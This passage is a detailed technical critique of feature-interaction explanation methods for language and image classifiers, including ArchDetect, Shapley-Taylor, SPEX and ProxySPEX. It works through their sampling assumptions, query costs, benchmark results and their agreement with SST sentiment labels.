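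The 0.50 must therefore come from the estimate. When all non-interacting pairs score exactly 0, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the share of interacting pairs that the estimate detects. On F2, an AUC that rounds to 0.50 means the estimate detected at most 3 of the 335 interacting pairs. On F4, detecting the three pairs of the small condition and none of the 190 in the conjunction gives 0.508, which matches the reported 0.51.

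Tsang and colleagues do not state, in either the published paper or the preprint, how they sampled the contexts or how many they drew. A sampler that switches each feature on with probability one half would produce this pattern, because it draws the one useful context for a 20-feature conjunction on average once in 262,144 draws. A sampler that followed the Shapley weights would draw it on average once in 19 draws. With that sampler, even one independent draw per pair would give about 0.53 on F2.

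The Shapley-Taylor scores support the same conclusion. The functions and the index are the same in the preprint and the published paper, but the score on F3 rose from 0.53 to 0.78, most likely because the sample was larger. Tsang and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the other methods "fail" to detect the interactions, and changed this to "often fail" in the published version.

Random orders, the usual sampler for this index, give AUCs fairly close to both the preprint's and the published ones. In any one order, only the last two features of a 20-feature conjunction come after all 18 others, so each order reveals one pair. For a conjunction of baseline values, each order reveals the 19 pairs that include the first feature. One order gives an expected AUC of 0.50, 0.53 and 0.51 on F2, F3 and F4, the same as in the preprint. Twenty orders give about 0.55, 0.77 and 0.56, close to the published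 0.55, 0.78 and 0.55. Other samplers could produce similar numbers, so this agreement suggests but does not prove that random orders were used.

ArchDetect does need fewer queries here. It finds every pair with 1,642, whereas 20 orders take about 16,400 and still miss most of the pairs in F2. But an estimator of the Shapley index can have the same advantage if it always includes the smallest and largest hybrids, as stratified sampling can. The benchmark also predates estimators such as the one by Fumagalli and colleagues.

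ArchDetect was certain to get perfect scores, because every interacting pair in all four functions has a nonzero second difference in at least one of the contexts that ArchDetect tests. Tsang and colleagues describe the functions as suited to those contexts. If the benchmark had included the reviewer's five-of-ten rule, ArchDetect and the exact Shapley index would both have scored 0.5 on it. Three random contexts, with each feature on half the time, would have had a 98% chance of detecting any given one of the rule's 45 pairs.

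### The assumption behind two contexts

Tsang and colleagues justify leaving out all other contexts by assuming that, in any set of more than three features, a mixture of instance values and baseline values does not cause an interaction among all of them (their Assumption 5). Their example is "bad terrible awful horrible movie". They consider it reasonable that "bad", "terrible", an underscore and "horrible" have no special joint effect, since the underscore means nothing. In the published version, they add that it makes more sense to look for interactions among the real words, to avoid spurious ones with the underscore.

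It is possible to work out which mixtures ArchDetect can find. Take a function that returns 1 only if certain features are on and certain others are off. With all other features off, a pair shows a second difference only if it includes every feature that must be on. With all other features on, it must include every feature that must be off. This gives the following results:

| Must be on | Must be off | Pairs that ArchDetect finds | Groups after merging |
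|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | all 6 | one group of four |
| 3 | 1 | the 3 pairs with the "off" feature | one group of four |
| 2 | 2 | the two "on" features, the two "off" features | two groups of two |
| 2 | 3 | the two "on" features | one pair, three single features |
| 3 | 3 | none | six single features |

Assumption 5 is somewhat stricter than necessary, because ArchDetect can recover a mixture of any size if only one feature differs from the rest. The mixed condition in F4 is an example, with two features on and one off. ArchDetect misses some interactions when at least two features must be on and at least two off, and it finds none when at least three must be on and at least three off.

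The assumption is also hard to test as stated, because it depends on how the function is written. If z₁ and z₂ are 1 when features 1 and 2 are on and 0 when they are off, then "feature 1 on and feature 2 off" is z₁(1 − z₂) = z₁ − z₁z₂. The right-hand side contains only conjunctions of features that are on. Any function of on/off switches can be rewritten this way, so the outputs alone can't show whether a mixture "causes" an interaction. The at-least-five rule never requires a feature to be off, and ArchDetect still misses its interactions. A testable version would be that every pair that interacts in some context also interacts in one of the two extreme contexts.

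Two of the reviewers questioned the assumption. One called it suspect and asked about "not a very good movie", where the hybrids "_ a very good _" and "not _ very _ _" might both contain interactions. Because the sentence has only five words, ArchDetect's queries cover all 32 hybrids, including these two. But its score for "very" and "good" uses only the contexts with none or all of the other words, so it ignores the difference for this pair when "a" is the only other word present. Computing that difference would take no additional queries.

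The other reviewer, who proposed the five-of-ten rule, doubted that the assumption always holds and asked whether it could be tested. The authors' clarifications satisfied this reviewer, and the first reviewer thanked the authors for clarifying. The meta-reviewer of the paper by Tsang and colleagues asked for clearer examples and a discussion of thresholds but did not mention the assumption.

In Jain and colleagues' tests on image classifiers, the blacked-out patches had a joint effect of their own. Depending on the model, they may also interact with the visible parts of the photograph.

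### The stability experiment

The published paper has one experiment that bears on the assumption in real models. Tsang and colleagues added contexts to ArchDetect's average one at a time and checked whether the top pairs changed. They used BERT on the test sentences of the film-review dataset SST, and ResNet152 on 100 random ImageNet test images.

After adding the nth context, they compared the top 5 or top 10 pairs with those from the first n − 1 contexts and recorded the overlap, which they called redundancy. One sequence started with the full context, then the empty one, then random contexts. The other was random throughout.

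In the first sequence, the overlap was very low at n = 2, so adding the empty context replaced many of the pairs that ranked highest with the full context alone. The two contexts therefore carry different information. The overlap jumped at n = 3, when the first random context was added, and soon leveled off. Tsang and colleagues take this as support for Assumption 5, since further contexts hardly changed the ranking.

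The ranking would become stable even if the assumption were false, because each new context has less weight in the average, one third for the third context and one tenth for the tenth. If the scores from different contexts were independent, the correlation between the average over n − 1 contexts and the average over n would still be √((n − 1)/n), which is 0.71 at n = 2, 0.82 at n = 3 and 0.95 at n = 10. Some of the leveling off therefore comes from averaging and is not evidence about the model.

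A pair that interacts strongly in a few contexts can also rank above a pair that interacts weakly in many, even after many contexts have been sampled. For example, one pair might have second differences of 4 in both extreme contexts and 0 in all others, while another has 0 in the extreme contexts and 2 in all others. The first pair's squares add up to 32 and stay there. The second pair's sum grows by 4 with each random context, so it overtakes the first at the ninth random context, when n = 11. The plots end at n = 10, where the first pair still ranks higher although the second interacts in far more of all possible contexts.

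The experiment shows that ArchDetect's top pairs don't depend much on a third context, but not that the omitted interactions are absent. A more direct test would list the top pairs once with the two extreme contexts and once with, say, 50 random contexts that exclude those two. The overlap between these lists would not rise automatically with the number of contexts, and any pair that appeared only in the random list might be an interaction that ArchDetect missed.

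At n = 2, the overlap was higher in the random sequence than in the one that started with the full and empty contexts, so the two random contexts agreed more than the full and empty ones did. Middle-sized contexts may therefore have their own ranking.

Tsang and colleagues also compared explanations with and without the empty context. Including it tended to produce groups with more salient words and image regions. They judged this by eye on ten sentences and ten images, and salience to a human viewer is not evidence that the model relies on those features. The comparison does not show the effect of contexts between the empty and full ones.

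### When to add random contexts

A random context needs 211 queries for 20 features, half as many as ArchDetect, because all pairs can share it. The analyst draws one random on/off setting for all p features and then, for each pair, sets its two features to each of the four on/off combinations.

1. With 15 features or fewer, skip the sampling and compute the signed and squared averages exactly from all hybrids.

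2. With more features, always start with ArchDetect's two contexts. Random contexts almost never reveal a large conjunction, and the two extreme ones reveal it immediately.

3. Check the resulting groups on random inputs. Switch whole groups on or off at random, and compare the model's output with the baseline output plus the ArchAttribute scores of the groups that are on. Twenty or thirty queries are enough to expose a large failure. For the five-of-ten rule, ArchDetect finds no groups and predicts 0 everywhere, but a quarter of all hybrids return 1. Comparing only the sum of the scores with the total change would miss this, because both are 0.

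4. Add random contexts if that check fails, or if removing any two features barely changes the output and any two features alone barely raise it. The second pattern is typical of a model that needs some minimum amount of evidence but not any particular piece of it.

5. Vary the size of the contexts. If each of 18 other features is on with probability one half, 97% of the contexts have between 5 and 13 of them on. It is better to draw the probability itself at random between 0 and 1 for each context, as the Shapley index implicitly does. The five-of-ten rule then shows up in a third of the draws, and a conjunction of 20 features in one draw out of 19.

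6. Choose the number of contexts according to the rarest interaction worth finding. If a pair interacts in a share s of the draws, m draws all miss it with probability (1 − s)^m. For a 95% chance of catching it at least once, the analyst needs 8 draws if s is one third and 59 if s is 5%. For a 20-word review, 59 contexts take about 12,400 queries, or two minutes at 100 queries a second.

7. Report the random contexts separately from ArchDetect's score. Averaging ten of them with the two extreme ones would usually cut the score of a pair in a 20-feature conjunction from 0.5 to 0.08. Record both the signed and the squared average for the random contexts.

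8. Judge stability by comparing two independent batches of random contexts instead of successive running averages. If the top pairs in the two batches differ, draw more.

9. Repeat any finding that appears only in random contexts with a different baseline. These inputs contain many placeholders at once, so they are the ones most likely to produce an interaction with the placeholder itself.

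## Finding interactions in long inputs

A 1,000-word document contains 499,500 pairs of words and about 166 million triples. ArchDetect would need 1,001,002 queries to test all the pairs, which would take almost three hours at 100 queries a second. Testing each pair in a single random context would take half as many queries. The regression for pairwise Faith-Shap scores has 500,501 coefficients.

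Most of these pairs probably interact very little. If only a few hundred sets of words matter, each query can test many candidates at once, much as a laboratory pools blood samples to find a few infected donors. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), short for Spectral Explainer, applies this idea to inputs of about 1,000 features. It assumes that the output depends on few interactions (sparsity), each involving few features (low degree).

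### Writing the output as parity terms

Every value function is a sum of terms, one for each set K of features:

v(S) = Σ F(K) · (−1)^|S ∩ K|

The term for K adds F(K) to the output if an even number of K's features are on and subtracts it if the number is odd, so it is called a parity term. The coefficient F(K) is the average of (−1)^|S ∩ K| · v(S) over all hybrids S. The full list of coefficients is the Fourier transform of v.

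Kang and colleagues use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as an example. Suppose a sentiment model returns the invented logits in the last column below. The coefficients are then −1 for "never", −0.5 for "fails", 1.5 for the pair and 0 for the constant, and the terms in each row add up to the logit:

| Words on | Term for "never" | Term for "fails" | Term for the pair | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
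| neither | −1 | −0.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| "never" | +1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| "fails" | −1 | +0.5 | −1.5 | −2 |
| both | +1 | +0.5 | +1.5 | 3 |

The pair's second difference is 3 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 6, which is four times its coefficient. With more features, F({i, j}) is a quarter of the average second difference over all contexts, so the pair's Banzhaf interaction is 4F({i, j}). For a set of m features, the factor is (−2)^m.

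Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld split the output into conjunction terms, each of which acts only when all the features in its set are on. Computing the term for a five-feature set means adding and subtracting 32 particular outputs, so random errors in the outputs grow almost sixfold. A parity coefficient averages over all outputs, so small errors stay small. Kang and colleagues say this difference is why an earlier algorithm, which searched for conjunction terms, failed in practice.

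The parity form also has a drawback. A conjunction of m features is a single term in the other form, but it splits into 2^m parity terms of size 1/2^m each. The cat classifier that requires ear, nose, fur and whiskers has 16 parity terms of size 1/16, and a conjunction of ten features has 1,024, each smaller than 0.001. A model can therefore be sparse in one form and not in the other.

### How SPEX finds the large terms

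SPEX has three settings: b = 8, C = 3 and t = 5. It works as follows.

1. Give every feature a random code of b bits. Then go through all 2^b = 256 settings of eight master switches. A feature is on if an odd number of the master switches in its code are on. Query the model on each of these 256 hybrids.

2. Compute the Fourier transform of the 256 outputs. This gives 256 numbers, each the sum of F(K) over a large group of sets K. Two sets fall into the same group if their members' codes add up to the same eight bits, counting 1 + 1 as 0. If the model has 100 large terms, each of them has a 68% chance of being the only large one in its group.

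3. Repeat the 256 queries with a fixed selection of features flipped, so that on becomes off and vice versa. This reverses the sign of F(K) if K contains an odd number of the flipped features, so each repetition answers one yes-or-no question about the large term in every group. Flipping one feature at a time would take 1,000 repetitions. SPEX takes its selections from a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications, and needs only 55.

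4. Read off each set from its pattern of sign changes. The decoder is certain to succeed if the number of features in the set plus the number of misread signs is at most t. With t = 5, it can identify a pair despite three misread signs, but a set of five only if every sign is right. As a check, the codes of the decoded features must add up to the group they came from.

5. Do all of this with C = 3 independent sets of codes. A term that shares its group with another large term under one set of codes is probably alone under another. In the example with 100 large terms, each term is alone at least once with a probability of about 97%.

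6. Subtract every decoded term from all the groups that contain it. This may leave another large term alone in its group, so decode again, and stop when nothing new appears.

The output is a list of sets, each with a coefficient. The sum of their parity terms is a surrogate, a simple function that approximates the model on hybrids of this one input.

Kang and colleagues estimate that SPEX needs roughly C · 2^b · t · log₂ p queries, which is about 38,000 for 1,000 features. The exact number is 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008, because each set of codes needs one unflipped run and 55 flipped ones. This number is the same for any input with 974 to 1,992 features. At 100 queries a second, SPEX takes about seven minutes, while ArchDetect takes almost three hours. SPEX also fixes all its queries in advance, so they can run in parallel.

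ArchDetect needs fewer queries than SPEX for inputs of up to 176 features. For 20 features, ArchDetect takes 422 queries and SPEX takes 21,504. The two methods also measure different things, because SPEX's queries keep each feature about half the time. For a 1,000-word document, 95% of SPEX's hybrids keep between 469 and 531 words, far from ArchDetect's two extreme contexts.

### Tests on reviews and question answering

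Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three datasets. For sentiment, they ran DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 160 film reviews of 8 to 2,047 words and recorded the logit for "positive". For question answering, they ran Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on 100 examples each from HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the researchers treated each sentence as a feature. DROP questions require counting, adding or sorting facts from a passage, and they treated each word as a feature. The value function measured how probable the original answer was under the model after the researchers replaced some of the text with a placeholder.

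They mainly measured R² on 10,000 random masks for each input, with every hybrid equally likely. R² is 1 if the surrogate predicts every output exactly and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average. In parity form, the squared coefficients (excluding the constant) add up to the variance of the output over all hybrids. The R² of a surrogate with correct coefficients is therefore the share of the variance that its terms account for.

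The table compares SPEX with two baselines. One is the better of LIME and Banzhaf values, which both score only single features. The other is second-order Faith-Banzhaf, which fits a function with a term for every feature and every pair of features. A dash means the method was infeasible to run.

| Dataset and length | SPEX | Single features | Faith-Banzhaf, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 16–31 words | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
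| Sentiment, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Sentiment, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | – |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | – |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

On most inputs short enough to enumerate all pairs, second-order scores come close to SPEX, and they are slightly better on HotpotQA inputs of 32 to 63 sentences. The exception is HotpotQA inputs of 8 to 15 sentences, where they reach only 0.63 against 0.87 for SPEX. With 16 to 31 sentences, third-order Faith-Banzhaf also beats SPEX, by 0.72 to 0.67. Kang and colleagues found that an even simpler method typically does better than both Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap at these lengths. It enumerates the parity terms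 of small sets and fits them by regression with a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero. The added complexity of SPEX is mainly worthwhile for inputs too long to enumerate these sets.

SPEX outperforms single-feature methods on long inputs, but its advantage ranges from 0.04 on DROP passages of 256 to 511 words to 0.24 on those of 128 to 255. The sentiment results for the longest reviews call for some caution because a standard DistilBERT model accepts at most 512 tokens. Unless the researchers adapted it, words past that point had no effect on the output, so the reviews contain fewer real features than their length suggests.

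SHAP did very badly on this measure, with an R² of −17 on the longest reviews. Shapley values have to add up to the change in output from the baseline to the full input, but a linear function built from them can be far off on half-masked inputs. The result shows that Shapley values are poor predictors on random hybrids of the input and the baseline, which is a different task from the one that defines them.

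Top-r removal tests the surrogate near the full input. The analyst uses the surrogate to choose the r features whose removal should change the output most, removes them, and divides the actual change by the size of the original output. On sentiment, SPEX did about as well as the second-order methods. On DROP and HotpotQA, it did better than every other method on inputs with 32 to 63 features and better than all the single-feature methods on longer inputs. When the output is a logit, dividing by its size makes scores hard to compare across inputs. For example, a change of 2 logits scores 20 for a review with a logit of 0.1 and 0.5 for a review with a logit of 4.

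HotpotQA also includes human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions and measured what share of the features in each were labeled sentences. SPEX scored higher than third-order Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap with any number of queries. In one 128-sentence example, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three labeled sentences. But a labeled sentence listed on its own also gets the maximum score, so a high score doesn't require finding which sentences work together. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) similarly objects that the annotators supplied a flat list, while SPEX returns combinations.

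The most direct test was an altered trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track and the lever isn't worth pulling. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini got this wrong 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX identified a four-way interaction among both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever". A later overview, *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026), reports that replacing "trolley" with synonyms such as "tram" had little effect, while replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero. This is good evidence that the group matters, because the words were replaced rather than masked. A control that replaced only "pulling" and "lever" would show whether the mistake depends on all four words.

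### Letting decision trees do the search

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) replaced the specially designed masks with random ones and the decoder with a proxy made of boosted decision trees. It then extracts the trees' parity terms with an exact recursion. At a split on feature i, the coefficient of each set K is the average of its coefficients in the two branches, and the coefficient of K ∪ {i} is half the difference between them ("off" branch minus "on" branch).

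In the "never fails" example, a tree might split on "never" and then on "fails" in both branches. The branch without "never" has leaves 0 and −2, which give −1 for the constant and 1 for "fails". The branch with "never" has leaves −1 and 3, which give 1 and −2. Combining the two branches gives 0 for the constant, −1 for "never", −0.5 for "fails" and (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 for the pair, the same as before.

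The algorithm keeps only the largest terms. In tests on reviews and image captions, about 200 terms gave the same R² as the full set. To convert these coefficients to Banzhaf interactions, Kang and colleagues use the factor (−2)^m for a set of m features. The conversion table in *ProxySPEX* prints −2 for sets of every size, which is correct only for single features.

Trees need less data because they assume a hierarchy, meaning that if a large set of features interacts, its smaller subsets also have sizable terms. A tree can then split on "never" because that word alone improves the prediction, and find "fails" on the next split. Butler and colleagues tested this assumption on 20 examples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. On average, for each set among an example's largest terms, more than 80% of its subsets with one feature fewer were also among the largest.

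That figure somewhat overstates the evidence for hierarchy. The only smaller subset of a single feature is the empty set, so every single-feature term scores 100% as long as the constant is on the list. The researchers also obtained the terms by running SPEX until its R² passed 0.9, so the list leaves out any terms that SPEX can't find. Still, the parity form itself should produce some hierarchy, because a conjunction of five words produces 32 parity terms of equal magnitude, one for each of its subsets.

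On the sentiment and captioning tasks, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth of SPEX's queries for the same R². The speedup was smaller, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for the captioning model, CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. Over four datasets, ProxySPEX's R² on 1,000 fresh masks per input was about 15 to 25% higher than a linear function of single features achieved, and removing the features it chose changed the output over 20% more than removing those the linear function chose.

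It is less clear how many queries ProxySPEX saves over SPEX at 1,000 features. Butler and colleagues used inputs of 60 to 512 features and budgets of 2 to 8 times p log₂ p, where p is the number of features. For 1,000 features, that would be 19,900 to 79,700 queries, while SPEX needs 43,008 with its standard settings. SPEX's budget grows only with log₂ p as long as 256 groups are enough.

Thies and colleagues, whose ProxySHAP method also uses trees, criticize ProxySPEX's extraction step. A tree of depth d can have up to 4^d parity terms, about a thousand at depth 5 and over a million at depth 10, so ProxySPEX has to discard terms, which reduces accuracy. ProxySHAP avoids that growth by computing each score directly from the leaves. They report that ProxySHAP had lower error and ran faster on inputs with more than 1,000 features, and that better tree settings improved ProxySHAP but not ProxySPEX.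 In the larger tabular tests, though, the explained models were again tree ensembles, which favors a tree proxy.

### Dense, faint and hidden interactions

SPEX depends on sparsity. If a model has 1,000 large terms instead of 100, each of the 256 groups holds about four, and only 2% of the terms are alone in their group, so the decoder has almost nothing to start from. Ten-bit codes would make 1,024 groups but raise the number of queries from 43,008 to 172,032.

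The terms that SPEX finds are sparse in every test, averaging about 370 for the shortest reviews and 82 for the longest. But SPEX can only find terms that stand out in their groups, so this is weak evidence that the model itself depends on so few terms. In the longest reviews, the 82 terms leave 29% of the variance unexplained, which may come from a great many small terms. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also reports highly sparse interactions in two language models on GoEmotions, a dataset of comments labeled by emotion.

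Terms too small to find act as noise. Suppose a model's output varies across random masks with a standard deviation of 2 logits, and these small terms account for 30% of the variance. Spread over 256 groups, they add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.07 to each. A pair with an average second difference of 0.6 has a coefficient of 0.15, and SPEX would misread on average less than one of its 55 signs, which the error-correcting code can easily correct. A pair with an average second difference of 0.3 would have seven or eight misread signs, too many to correct. Random variation in the model's own answers adds to the noise.

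ProxySPEX has a different weakness, because it can miss interactions between features that have no average effect individually. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two features is on and 0 otherwise. The second difference is −2 in every context, so both ArchDetect and SPEX can detect the pair. But with either feature fixed, the average output is 0.5, so splitting on either one first doesn't improve the tree's predictions. With 1,000 features, the tree will probably split on others that look useful by chance. Butler and colleagues confirmed that the boosted trees did poorly on an artificial function made of ten random five-feature parity terms, with no terms on smaller subsets of those features.

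A high R² doesn't rule out missed interactions either. If 20 words of a long document add 5 logits only when all 20 are present, the conjunction adds only about 0.00002 to the variance over random masks. A surrogate could ignore the conjunction and still have an R² of 0.99, even though the conjunction decides the prediction on the actual document. Removing one word at a time from the full text would reveal it, because each of the 20 removals would lower the logit by 5. This takes 1,000 queries for a 1,000-word document, and ArchDetect can then test the 20 words for interactions with 422 more.

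Candidates from either method also take few queries to confirm. Measuring a pair's second difference in ArchDetect's two contexts takes six queries, plus two that all pairs share, so 50 candidates take at most 302. If a pair has a large coefficient but a second difference near zero in both contexts, the model uses that interaction mainly when about half of the text is missing. Recomputing R² on masks that keep 90% of the words is also useful. If R² drops sharply, the surrogate describes heavily masked text better than it describes the document.

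## Detecting word interactions in BERT sentiment classifiers

Most sentences are short enough for a detector to test every pair of words. Tsang and colleagues did this with a BERT classifier trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews. Annotators had rated the sentiment of each sentence and the phrases in it, so the researchers could compare their scores with human judgments.

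### The 2020 procedure

1. Fine-tune BERT on SST and save the weights, since retraining with another random seed may change the interactions.

2. Split the sentence with BERT's tokenizer. Each piece is one feature, including punctuation marks.

3. To switch a piece off, replace it with the token for "_". Leave the special markers that BERT needs at the start and end of the input.

4. Record the class logit.

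5. Run ArchDetect with step sizes of 1 and group the top three pairs.

6. Score every group and every remaining piece with ArchAttribute. The figures in the paper color the text by score and connect interacting pieces with arrows. They leave out the individual scores of stop words, which are common words such as "the".

The sentence "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie" has nine pieces, counting the commas, so ArchDetect needs 92 queries. Querying all 512 hybrids would take only about five seconds, so the averages can be computed exactly.

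### Four words for "bad"

Tsang and colleagues took that sentence from the paper that introduced Integrated Hessians, a method that extends integrated gradients to pairs of features. BERT classifies the sentence as negative, but Integrated Hessians and the Shapley-Taylor index give positive scores to "bad, terrible", "bad, awful" and "bad, horrible". ArchAttribute gives all three pairs negative scores.

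The positive scores are what one would expect from near-synonyms. Suppose the logit depends only on how many of the four adjectives are present, with these invented values:

| Adjectives present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0 | −3 | −4 | −4.5 | −4.75 |

Each additional adjective lowers the logit by less than the one before. The second difference of any two adjectives is therefore positive. It is +2 when the other two are absent, +0.5 when one of them is present and +0.25 when both are. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each adjective −3 and each of the six pairs +1.21, for a total of −4.75. ArchAttribute gives each pair −4 and all four adjectives together −4.75.

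In this example, ArchDetect gives all six pairs the same score, 2.03, so its choice of three is arbitrary. Of the 20 possible choices, 16 connect all four adjectives into one group, which gets the correct total of −4.75. The other four connect only three adjectives, so ArchAttribute gives −4.5 to the group and −3 to the remaining adjective. Their sum, −7.5, overstates the effect by more than half. The three pairs in the paper's comparison all contain "bad", so they would merge into one group of four.

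Tsai and colleagues report a similar overlap among words of praise. A reviewer remembers watching *Satya* for the first time and being "completely blown away". Faith-Shap gives "remember" a score of 0.337 and "blown, away" 0.293, but "remember, blown" gets −0.158. The model's probability for this review is 0.994, and the scores are small enough to be changes in probability. If they are, some of the overlap may arise because probability cannot exceed 1, rather than from the words themselves. Recomputing the scores on the logit would show whether it does.

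### Word pieces, repeated words and distant pairs

In "I regret to report that these ops are just not extreme enough", ArchDetect's three pairs merge into the group "regret, not, extreme, enough", which has a strongly negative score. The Shapley index, Shapley-Taylor and Integrated Hessians all list "not, extreme" among their five strongest pairs. This agreement between methods is better evidence of an interaction than a plausible color in a visualization, although the methods all explain the same model and the baseline could cause the same artifact in each.

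Another test sentence is "A lousy movie that's not merely unwatchable, but also unlistenable". BERT's tokenizer splits it into 20 pieces, among them "lou", "-sy" and two copies of "un". Tsang and colleagues highlight the link between "lou-sy" and "un" because the pieces are far apart. Methods that score only contiguous phrases can't detect such a group. The three other pair methods also rank the pairs of "un" with each half of "lousy" among their top five.

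The same example shows a drawback of using word pieces as features. Joining "lou", "-sy" and "un" takes at least two of the three pairs that the analyst keeps, and one of those pairs may only reassemble "lousy". With whole words as features, a single pair could connect "lousy" to "unwatchable". The sentence would have 13 features instead of 20, so ArchDetect would need 184 queries instead of 422, and computing the exact averages would also be feasible.

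A detected group can also include only some of a word's pieces. In "Arguably the year's silliest and most incoherent movie", the tokenizer splits "incoherent" into "inc", "-oh", "-ere" and "-nt", and the detected group contains all of these except "inc". This is more likely due to the cutoff at three pairs than to the model treating "-oherent" as negative.

A list of pairs is ambiguous when the same piece appears more than once in a sentence. The Shapley and Shapley-Taylor lists for the "lousy" sentence both include the pair "un, un", whose pieces come from "unwatchable" and "unlistenable". A pair such as "lou, un" could refer to either "un". Every reported pair should therefore include the positions of its pieces.

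When a whole word occurs twice, the analyst has to decide whether to give each copy its own switch. With separate switches, the two copies often interact like near-synonyms. If one "bad" lowers the logit by 3 and two lower it by 3.4, the second difference is −3.4 + 3 + 3 + 0 = +2.6. The pair may then rank in the top three just because the reviewer repeated a word. A shared switch frees that place for another pair and measures the combined effect of both copies, but the analyst can't tell from it whether only one copy matters, such as the one next to "not".

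In the slider display example, Tsang and colleagues describe the negativity of "predictable" and "but" as turning positive through interaction with "jumps", "with" and "style". The group's color alone doesn't show that, because the group's score also includes the words' separate effects. If "predictable" contributed −1, "but" −0.5, "jumps" +0.5, "with" 0 and "style" +2.5 with no interaction, the group would still score +1.5. To find out whether the rest of the sentence changes the effect of "predictable", the analyst can compare the word's effect alone with its effect in context, as in Oh's labels.

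### Agreement with human labels

For the quantitative test, Tsang and colleagues scored phrases from the SST test set and correlated these scores with human sentiment ratings on a five-point scale. They left out the labels of whole sentences. They also computed a second correlation for only single words that the tokenizer does not split. For each method, they used the top and bottom 10% of scores.

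| Method | Word correlation | Phrase correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ArchAttribute | 0.745 | 0.836 |
| Sampling Occlusion | 0.670 | 0.794 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.657 | 0.286 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.473 | 0.737 |
| Difference | 0.333 | 0.639 |
| Shapley index | 0.160 | −0.018 |
| Integrated Hessians | – | 0.128 |

Sampling Occlusion removes a phrase and averages the effect over sampled versions of the neighboring words. The Difference method, described earlier, removes the phrase from the full sentence.

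ArchAttribute has the highest value in both columns, and Tsang and colleagues report similar results when they keep more of the scores. But the methods' results in the phrase column aren't directly comparable. Methods that can't handle sets of arbitrary size, such as Shapley-Taylor, ran only on pairs. The phrases with the top and bottom 10% of scores also differ between methods, and selecting extreme scores tends to raise a correlation.

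The test's design also favors ArchAttribute, because SST's annotators rated each phrase on its own, and ArchAttribute measures the model's output for a phrase on its own, minus its output for the baseline. A high correlation therefore mostly shows that BERT rates isolated phrases as people do. In the earlier example "not very good", ArchAttribute gives "good" +2 and Difference gives it −0.5. Both scores are correct, since "good" raises the logit on its own and lowers it slightly after "not very". But the human label for "good" is positive, so only ArchAttribute's score agrees with it.

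The pair indices perform worst because they measure how much two words depend on each other, not whether the phrase is favorable. A correlation near zero, such as the Shapley index's −0.018, is therefore unsurprising.

The word column is harder to explain. If pairs also receive scores, Shapley-Taylor scores a single word by its effect alone, as ArchAttribute does, so Shapley-Taylor should also reach 0.745. If only single words receive scores, Shapley-Taylor and the Shapley index both give each word its Shapley value, so their results should agree. The reported 0.657 and 0.160 fit neither case. At least one of them must contain a large sampling error or come from a calculation that departs from the definition.

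None of these numbers measures detection, because the phrases came from SST and the correlations would be the same if ArchDetect had never run. A reviewer of the paper by Tsang and colleagues asked whether the good performance came from the detector, the attribution score or the combination, and recommended pairing ArchAttribute with other detectors. The published appendix does this for example sentences and images, but gives no numerical score. For BERT, the evidence on ArchDetect itself is limited to such examples and the stability experiment.

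### Right for non-human reasons

Another reviewer objected to using human labels as ground truth. A model may reach its prediction for different reasons than people do, so a method with a low correlation with human labels may still describe the model correctly. The same reviewer questioned using a linear model's coefficients as the reference for single words. The published paper uses the SST word labels instead, which resolves this objection but not the main one.

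A third reviewer saw no link between agreement with labels and interpretability, and suggested a study with human participants. Tsang and colleagues promised to discuss the link in the revised paper, which satisfied this reviewer. The meta-reviewer also asked them to address the framing around interpretability.

The published reply is that explanations should be coherent, meaning consistent with what people already believe. Tsang and colleagues object to a positive score for "bad, awful" on the same grounds, and they present the labels as a measure of coherence.

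That is a reasonable defense of the labels as a measure of plausibility, but it doesn't answer the objection about faithfulness. Suppose a classifier has learned that reviews with the word "sequel" are usually negative. A faithful explanation would mark "sequel" as strongly negative, and if the human label is neutral, it would score lower than an explanation that left out the shortcut. Coherence is least useful as a goal when the model is wrong, which is when an analyst most needs the explanation.

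Some tasks don't have labels of this kind. In *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody knows which words should reveal a machine-written text. They used Faith-Shap to pick out influential words, and about 70% of the people they asked preferred their explanation report to a plain list of scores. This again measures how much explanations appeal to readers.

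### Removing and keeping pairs

Faithfulness tests check an explanation against the model's behavior. Comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction changes when the highlighted words are removed, and sufficiency measures how well those words alone preserve it. When both are measured on the logit, a pair's comprehensiveness is its Difference score, and its sufficiency depends on v({i, j}), the output also used in its ArchAttribute score.

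Neither quantity shows whether the words interact, because two strong words with separate effects do well on both. The interaction appears only in comparison with the single removals. Write D for the drop in the output when the named words are removed from the full sentence. Then the second difference with all other words present is

Dᵢ + Dⱼ − Dᵢⱼ

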